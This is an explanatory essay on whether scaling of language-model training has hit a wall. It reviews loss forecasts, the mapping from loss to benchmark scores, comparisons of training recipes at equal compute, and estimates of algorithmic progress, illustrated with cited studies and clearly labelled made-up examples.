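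Power laws have also extrapolated accurately outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to the losses of models trained on particle-physics data, then used it to predict the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. For each model size in the fit, the team had tried several learning rates and kept the best run, which probably made the predictions more accurate.

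The range of model sizes and amounts of text in the ladder can matter more than the formula. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs far outside the fitted range. The typical error was about 2.5% when the formula was fitted to a full grid of model sizes and amounts of text, and about 10% when it was fitted to a sparse, L-shaped subset of that grid. A formula that lets the size and data penalties interact reduced the error to 1.6% with the sparse subset, but barely improved on the Chinchilla formula with the full grid.

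A small percentage error can be large compared with the expected improvement in loss. An error of 1% on a loss of 1.9 is 0.019, which is between a quarter and a third of the gain that the two Chinchilla fits predict from ten times the compute. An error of 2.5% is about as large as the entire gain that the refit predicts. A forecast needs to be accurate to a few tenths of a percent before a miss reveals much about a single tenfold step, and Delphi's main forecast is one of the few that were that accurate. Delphi's largest run used about a sixth of the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, so its result cannot rule out a wall at the scale of today's largest models.

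### Misses that have other causes

A badly chosen learning rate can distort a scaling law or spoil the run that tests it. OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, designed for 130 billion tokens. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, and much of the improvement comes late, when the rate is small. A loss measured partway through a long schedule is therefore higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the shared schedule made shorter training look less effective than it was, and that this contributed to the study's advice to spend most new compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, the study recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text.

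Hyperparameters that work for small models may also be wrong for large ones. Marin's recipe lowers the learning rate as the amount of training text grows, multiplying it by (2.5 billion/D)^0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. For the 600-billion-token run, this factor is 0.19. Without it, the learning rate would have been about five times as high, and that alone might have made the loss miss the forecast. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) tries to separate real changes in the slope from apparent bends caused by keeping hyperparameters fixed as training scales up. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, its corrections lowered the estimated exponent for how fast model size should grow with compute from 0.67 to 0.53.

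Repeated text can produce another false wall. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed while increasing model size and the number of passes over the text. With standard settings the models overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training text that did not help them predict new text. The team then retuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and found that the best value was 30 times the usual one. With that change, loss again fell as a power law in model size. Someone who tried only the standard settings could have mistaken a tuning problem for a limit. The shortage of text still limits how far loss can fall, though, because the power law has its own irreducible loss for that fixed amount of text.

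If a developer changes the mix of text between the ladder and the large run, the old forecast no longer applies. One remedy is to include the mix in the formula. *InfoLaw* (2026) does this by accounting for text quality and the amount of repetition. Its formula predicted the loss for unseen mixes and models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.

Large runs can also become unstable. When Marin scaled up its existing recipe to a model with 32 billion parameters, the loss spiked many more times than it had with 8 billion. Trials with 70 billion parameters had also shown fewer spikes than the 32-billion model, so size alone cannot explain them. Models often recover quickly from a spike, but a model that doesn't may finish with a higher loss than expected for its size and training.

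Developers can look for such problems before a run ends. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that losses partway through training follow a scaling law with the same exponent as final losses, if the models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. A developer can therefore compare a half-finished run with a forecast for the halfway point. A gap that opened at a loss spike or a change in the training text suggests a specific fault to fix. A gap present from the start is harder to attribute to a specific fault, although a poor learning rate could also cause one.

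### Bends that the ladder cannot reveal

Even a perfect ladder supports a forecast only if the same law continues above it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes scaling curves as a series of power laws joined at "breaks", where the slope changes. With one break, the formula is

L(x) = E + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here x is the scale, for example training compute, and b sets the size of the reducible loss. The break is at d, and f controls how gradual it is. Far below d, the expression in square brackets is almost 1, so the reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. Far above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The loss therefore falls more slowly after the break if c₁ is negative, and faster if c₁ is positive.

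Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exponent drops from 0.15 to 0.05 at a fairly sharp break (c₁ = −0.10 and f = 0.25). The largest model in the ladder has a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs, and its reducible loss is 0.30. A straight extrapolation to 100 times that model's compute predicts a reducible loss of 0.150, but the true value is 0.189, which is 0.039 higher. At the top of the ladder, the break changes the loss by less than 0.000001, which is too little for any developer to measure. The small models' results are therefore equally consistent with a break and with no break.

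A gradual break is easier to detect. With f = 1 instead of 0.25, the change at the top of the ladder is about 0.003, which a developer might detect by training many models. But a slightly higher E could produce much the same flattening, so the ladder alone may not show whether the curve is bending or approaching its irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their experiments, and Zhao and Ren argue that some curvature is normal at finite sizes, because several power laws with different exponents contribute to the loss.

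The formula is better at describing breaks than at predicting them because it is so flexible. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that it extrapolated accurately on many curves and often needed few breaks, but also that with enough segments it can match any smooth curve, so someone could fit it to almost any disappointing result afterwards. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain, and therefore predicts a range instead of a single curve. How much of that range allows for an unseen break depends on how common breaks were in the curves the method learned from. To find out whether there is a break at a given scale, a developer has to train a model beyond it, and preferably several, because a single high loss could equally come from a bad run.

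## From lower loss to better task performance

A task wall occurs when loss keeps falling but task scores stop improving. To test for one, researchers have to forecast the score expected at each level of loss. These forecasts have been much less reliable than forecasts of loss itself.

### From compute to loss to score

In the traditional method, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it, researchers first fit loss against training compute, then fit the benchmark score against loss. They often use the loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of the loss on general text.

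The second fit is usually an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, because a score has a floor and a ceiling. Guessing on a test with four choices per question gives about 25%. The ceiling may be below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. With invented numbers, the curve might be

score = 25 + 70 / (1 + e^(20 × (L − 2.15)))

where L is the loss. The score runs from 25% to 95% and changes fastest at a loss of 2.15. The table combines this curve with the made-up loss law from the first section.

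| Loss | Training compute (relative) | Score | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 25% | – |
| 2.4 | 3 | 25% | under 1 point |
| 2.3 | 10 | 28% | 3 points |
| 2.2 | 40 | 44% | 16 points |
| 2.1 | 190 | 76% | 32 points |
| 2.0 | 1,300 | 92% | 16 points |
| 1.9 | 13,000 | 95% | 3 points |
| 1.8 | 250,000 | 95% | under 1 point |

Every step lowers the loss by 0.1, and the loss law holds throughout. The test score is nearly flat across the first three models and again across the last three because of how it depends on loss. Someone who tested only the first three might conclude that compute does not help with this task, while someone who tested only the last three would see a gain of 3 points from nearly 200 times the compute and might report a wall.

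The curve also magnifies errors where it is steepest, so forecasts are least accurate where models are improving fastest. An error of 0.018 in the predicted loss, the average for Marin's Delphi forecasts, changes the predicted score by about 6 points in the steepest part of the curve, but by less than 0.2 points at a loss of 1.9.

### Forecasts that worked

The two-step method makes sense only if loss tracks ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 public models from many developers. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. Among general-purpose models, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Average scores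 typically fell about 3 points from the line.

Compression predicts task scores better when the compressed text resembles the task. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, the correlation weakened to −0.62. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen benchmark questions during training. The study covered only pretrained models that were already competent at the tasks, which may be why the relation looked straight, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

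A correlation among finished models is still not a forecast. OpenAI made a forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and registered it before training ended. It skipped the loss and fitted a power law straight from compute to the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

−(average of log pass rate) = A × C^(−α)

OpenAI fitted its forecast to models that had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group that OpenAI charted and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because small models solve them too rarely to measure a pass rate, but a task wall could easily show up on those problems first.

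*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta first fitted the relationship between training compute and the loss on correct answers, using models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. It then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much compute as the largest model in the first fit. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the forecast was only slightly too low. The model scored 96.9% after post-training, so the forecast probably fell near the flat top of the curve, where even a poor estimate of the loss would have had little effect on the predicted accuracy.

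Forecasting task scores by way of the loss may add error. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two-step method with a direct power law from compute to the logarithm of accuracy. It forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The average relative error was 6.4% with the two-step S-curve and 2.0% with the direct law. The two-step curves had often fit the smaller models better, so a good fit did not guarantee a good forecast. The direct law was reliable only above a minimum amount of compute that varied by task.

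### Progress hidden near zero

On hard tasks, a small model may fail almost every time, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. One remedy is to allow more attempts and measure pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured it on 128 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters.

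The team fitted three laws, which predict the pass rate from compute, from parameters and tokens, or from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. All three forecast the most expensive model about equally well. The compute law needed at least one model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, a much shorter reach than the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI had managed for GPT-4. It has the form

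−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is compute and the other constants depend on k. With one attempt, the fitted E₀ was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or 14%. With 100 attempts, E₀ was zero and the limit vanished. The same models therefore seemed to face a wall or not, depending on how many attempts the researchers counted. The largest Llama 3 model scores 96.8% on GSM8K, so 14% was certainly no limit for language models in general.

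Another remedy is to give the models help. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues turned each benchmark into a series of easier versions. They showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, or a solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without it. Above a minimum score, their formula is

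accuracy = F + (G − F) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is the S-curve, F and G are its lower and upper limits, C is compute and H is the amount of help. Because the formula adds log C and H together, a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. Researchers can fit the constants using models that have help, then set H to zero to forecast how a larger model will do without it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on the Delphi models, which score close to zero on GSM8K when trained with less than about 10²² FLOP. The largest, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9%. A hinted law fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP came within 3 points of that score. A standard fit to the same models predicted about half the actual score, 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced that error to 12 points.

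This was not an advance forecast, and it depended on a stronger model that was given the full solution. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including cases with simpler hints, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

### Why scores stray from the loss

Many tasks do not follow a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) closely followed the expected line between transformed loss and score, and the other 28 were irregular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found similar variety across 66 tasks, with some scores rising, some levelling off and some falling. It trained a neural network to extend each model's past scores without assuming any particular curve, which cut the average error from 3.56% to 1.99%.

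The 39% figure excludes some tasks that improved with more compute but did so suddenly or noisily. Whether a task showed a clean trend also depended on how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

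*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to particular wrong answers, so a researcher would have to predict those too. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, 3.22 instead of 3.91, but it chooses the wrong answer.

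The team measured the effect in five model families, using ARC Challenge as its main illustration. For about 90% of the questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. The share of questions above that threshold fell to 40% when the team divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed choices. The share fell further when the team marked each answer right or wrong.

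Loss also depends on how confident a model is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analysed a model that chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is

−a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.70, because its loss on each mistake is 4.6. Anyone choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model. The overconfident model would have to be right 89% of the time to match the other model's loss.

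Loss could therefore fall because a model became less overconfident, without any gain in accuracy. This is probably a bigger problem in comparisons between models from different developers than between models in one ladder, where confidence is likely to change more gradually. Veličković and colleagues found that choosing models by perplexity most often led to the wrong choice when the test data differed from the training data.

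Differences in training text explain much of the conflicting evidence. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if model size, architecture or tokenizer changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some runs repeated their text and others added paraphrases of it, but for each task, all the runs fell on a single curve relating performance to bits per byte.

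Lower loss doesn't always mean better task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models that had identical pretraining loss but differed substantially on tasks, and cases where translation quality declined while loss kept improving. Changing the mix of training text from one model to the next is also likely to shift the curve relating loss to task scores.

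### What a compute budget can reach after post-training

Most people use post-trained models, so a flat score before post-training may not matter to them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates what score a model can reach after post-training, given its pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-curve of score against pretraining compute for each benchmark. The fitting method penalises a curve that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 98% of models with a given amount of compute score no higher than the curve.

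At 10²⁴ FLOP, this boundary was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro, and 54% on hard mathematics problems. Only about one model in 50 scored higher, so a developer using ordinary methods should expect to score lower. The study's description of such scores as attainable with high probability is therefore too generous.

An upper boundary is still a better test of scaling than an average. If hobbyists release hundreds of badly tuned versions of one large model, the average score at that level of compute drops, even though the same compute can achieve as much as before. The boundary barely moves. One freak result, such as a model trained on the test questions, also affects the boundary less than it affects the single best score. Among models without post-training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. The best scores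 after post-training rose with compute much more consistently.

The team fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next to see whether it lasts. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models raised the boundary, mainly at the high-compute end, where a task wall would have flattened it. Better training methods may have caused the rise, though. The comparisons also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so they do not show what happens with larger models.

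Post-training cannot always make up for weak pretraining. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B before and after post-training. Post-training made correct answers more likely on problems where the pretrained model already had some chance of success, but both versions failed completely on the hardest problems. A score that stays at zero through reinforcement learning may therefore mean the model needed better pretraining.

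### How much a failed fit counts against scaling

A single failed fit is weak evidence of a task wall, because such failures are common even when scaling works. If 61% of tasks depart from the expected line without a wall, and all tasks would depart from it with one, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.61, or about 1.6. That would raise a 25% probability of a task wall to only 35%. More failures would add little evidence if they had the same cause, such as measuring the loss on unsuitable text.

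The evidence for a wall becomes much stronger if loss keeps falling across models trained with the same recipe while their scores on many unrelated tasks stall well below the ceiling. Researchers should also check whether the stall remains when they allow more attempts, give hints or measure the probability of correct answers. If results keep improving under any of these tests, the models are still improving in ways the ordinary score is too coarse to detect.

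A stall may also end at larger scale. OpenAI reported this for Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest that collected examples of larger models doing worse. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Even a real stall may be specific to one mix of training text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the models improved with scale on general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics at every level of compute tested, a task wall for that mix. Models they trained on a mix that included code and mathematics did improve on those tasks as compute grew.

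## Comparisons that hold training compute equal

Progress from one model release to the next does not show how much extra compute helped, because the company has usually changed the training text and methods too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that compute has grown while methods have improved, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

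Researchers can separate the effect of a better training recipe from the effect of more compute in two ways. In an equal-compute comparison, they train an old recipe and a new one with the same amount of compute to see how much better the new recipe is. In a same-recipe comparison, they train one recipe with two amounts of compute to see how much the extra compute improves the results.

The table gives invented losses for both recipes. The old one follows the made-up scaling law from the first section, and the new one reaches the same losses with a third of the compute. In the last column, all extra compute is wasted.

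| | Compute of 1 | Compute of 10, scaling law holds | Compute of 10, complete loss wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 2.500 | 2.300 | 2.500 |
| New recipe | 2.399 | 2.219 | 2.399 |

Each column compares recipes at equal compute. The new recipe does better in every column, including the one with the wall, so these comparisons can't test for a wall. You can test for one by comparing results along a row, where the recipe stays the same.

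Outsiders usually see only the old recipe with a compute of 1 and the new recipe with a compute of 10. If the law holds, the loss falls by 0.281 between these two releases. If scaling has hit a complete wall, the loss still falls by 0.101, so outsiders would see progress even though the extra compute had achieved nothing. A new recipe good enough to reach a loss of 2.219 with a compute of 1 would hide the wall completely, because the two releases would look exactly as they do when the law holds.

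### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express the advantage of a new recipe as a compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new recipe needs. If the old recipe needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is 3.

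Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea with a graph of capability against log compute, where a better recipe moves the curve to the left. The gain is the same at every scale if the new curve is parallel to the old one, and grows with compute if the new curve is steeper. Epoch AI also compares two real models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that recipes became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year.

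A new recipe can show a large gain in compute efficiency without being a great advance. Suppose the new recipe cuts the reducible loss by 10%. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old recipe's reducible loss by 20%, the old recipe needs about 3 times the compute to catch up. If each tenfold increase cuts it by only 5%, the old recipe needs about 113 times the compute. If the old recipe has hit a wall, no amount of compute is enough, so the gain is infinite. Reports of rapid efficiency gains are therefore compatible with a wall, and a wall could make the gains look larger.

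Comparisons at equal compute can also leave out some of the compute when a model is distilled, meaning trained to imitate a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, while using 3% as much training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate.

### Six years of recipes and data sets

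In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of better training text from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, including its architecture and training settings, and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model.

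The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a later open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb draw on scrapes of the wider web, and their makers train a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared these models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing loss on one fixed text would have given an advantage to models trained on similar text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

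At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better models a gain of 3.7. If the two multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Separate effects for the model and the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the gains were mostly independent, and newer text helped older models about as much as newer ones.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also roughly estimates that better data contributed more than better learning algorithms to the low cost of nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks and costs about 600 times less to train. It suggests a factor of 8 from data and a factor of 5 from learning algorithms, with the rest from cheaper hardware and more efficient software. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they add little to the experimental evidence.

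The experiment may be weak evidence about the largest models, which use millions of times more compute. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for these models. A small model has little capacity, and each poor page wastes some of it, while a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps when compute is small but that not filtering at all is best with enough compute.

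The experiment probably also understates the value of improvements to models. Many of these improvements make larger training runs possible by keeping them stable or letting them fit in memory, which a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly needs. The ranking of data above models could therefore reverse at the frontier.

Patel and Han trained at several levels of compute, so they can compare runs of the same recipe, but only up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They suggest that if most of the gains come from better text, and synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute for new human writing, the main source of improvement will stall. They had no particular reason to expect this and did not test synthetic text. Such a stall would slow the improvement of recipes, but each recipe could still gain as much from extra compute as before.

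### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from a statistical model fitted to the results of 103 Transformers and 127 other models. The Transformer is the architecture behind today's leading language models, and it replaced older networks such as the LSTM.

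Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible for this progress. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, were together worth a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

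To see whether the rest came from scale, the team trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093, which implies that lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times the compute for a Transformer and about 100 times for an LSTM. Both kept improving, so neither had hit a wall, but extra compute helped the LSTM much less.

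Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. Adopting DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

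*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains how this can mislead. Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025 because models became larger. Anyone using the LSTM as a baseline would report algorithmic progress of about 39% a year. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar calculation for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. As compute grows, these models' advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their assumed advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

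If this explanation is right, much of what people count as algorithmic progress would not have happened without larger training runs. A pause in compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too, and might look like a wall even if every training recipe still followed its scaling law.

The large estimates are uncertain, though. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimates require extrapolating the curves across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and that similar effort might have produced LSTMs that scale better.

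Another objection is that the paper stops in 2023 and so leaves out recent methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to later refinements in the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Even with an allowance for these and other omissions, its guess is still that learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018. The paper also excludes reinforcement learning. These gaps make the paper a poor guide to progress since 2023, but they are not a reason to reject its account of the earlier period.

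Some of the omitted evidence even supports its main claim. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two papers that estimate a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

Data is a more serious gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and left it out of their total, although they suggest that better data might be worth up to a factor of 3. They cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web data sets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Patel and Han measured a much larger factor, 12, with less compute, but they used different data sets and tests.

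### Measuring a new recipe at two scales

If the gain from a better training recipe grows with compute, the measured gain depends on how much compute researchers use when they compare recipes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and another with a better recipe and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3. The company then uses the new recipe to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The old recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, so the gain is now 2.5.

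Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that improve their own software could cause very rapid progress without more chips. The lower figure is the right one for that question because it leaves out the benefit of extra compute. He guesses that the two figures differ little in practice, because companies compare recipes every few months and compute grows little in that time.

The same two measurements can also test for a wall, because the company has trained the new recipe with two amounts of compute. In Davidson's example, tripling the new recipe's compute improved the model as much as quadrupling the old recipe's compute would have. If the extra compute had achieved nothing, the larger model, like the smaller one, would have matched only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the old recipe. Since it used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its gain would have been 0.83, and the new recipe would look worse than the old one at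 the larger scale.

A gain that shrinks as compute grows is therefore a warning sign, but it could come from a method that mainly helps small models, as data filtering may. The calculation also relies on a forecast of the old recipe's performance, because nobody used that recipe to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the forecast underestimates the old recipe, the new one will seem to scale better than it does.

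### Estimating yearly progress from released models

Ordinary researchers cannot retrain the leading models, so Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from models that companies had already released. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but a different scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

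capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a recipe, so the differences in their scores should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. With k fixed at this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

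Scores at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year in total. On these figures, slightly more than half of that progress would have continued with no growth in compute. But the answer depends heavily on which Llama family supplies k:

| Family | k | Gain in score from ten times the compute | Yearly gain in efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4× (1–10×) |
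| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20× (7–50×) |

Llama 3.1 gives the highest estimate of algorithmic progress because its scores rose least with compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but found no good reason to exclude it. For detecting a wall, k is more useful than the estimate of algorithmic progress because it comes from comparing models built with the same recipe. It was positive in all three families, and four models per family are too few to conclude that newer recipes gain less from compute.

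The formula cannot reveal a wall, because it assumes that k is the same for every recipe and at every scale. If extra compute stopped helping the largest models, the method would wrongly attribute their lower scores to slower algorithmic progress. GPT-4.5, for example, had about ten times GPT-4's compute and scored 0.49 higher. At the average k, compute accounts for 0.39 of this, leaving only 0.10 for nearly two years of better methods, when the usual rate would give almost 0.6. GPT-4.5 lacked the reasoning training that raised other models' scores, which may explain the shortfall. The extra compute may also have helped less than results from the Llama models suggest.

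Other estimates vary even more, with those Epoch AI collected ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch's own best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate than most. A commenter there objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. Later models could match them with much less compute, which is weak evidence of how fast the best recipes were improving.

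### Anthropic's statement on algorithmic progress

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument on the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that compute remains an important foundation for AI development.

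backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Kaplan's statement is not evidence either way on whether scaling has stopped working. By the average figures from Ho and colleagues, if compute triples in a year, the capability score rises by 0.18 from the added compute and 0.30 from better algorithms. Algorithms then account for 62% of the progress, even though compute helps as much as before. They would account for all of it if compute did not grow, or if compute tripled but had stopped helping.

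The statement isn't evidence against a wall either, because better recipes can hide one. Anthropic could provide evidence by publishing results for models trained with the same recipe on several widely spaced amounts of compute, including the amount it used for its largest model.

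## How to tell a bend in a curve from noise

Developers rarely publish results for one recipe at several scales, so most public arguments about a wall start with a chart of scores or losses by release date. If the newest points fall short of the old trend, progress may have slowed, but a few weak models could produce the same pattern by chance. Statisticians have tests for a trend break, a date at which the slope changes by more than noise would explain. But economists developed many of these tests for series with hundreds of observations, and a chart of leading AI models may have only a dozen.

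### One line or two

The simplest description of a series is a straight line, score = a + b × t, where t is the release date and b is the slope. The alternative is two lines that meet at a date T:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Up to T, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After T, the slope is b + c, so a slowdown means c is negative.

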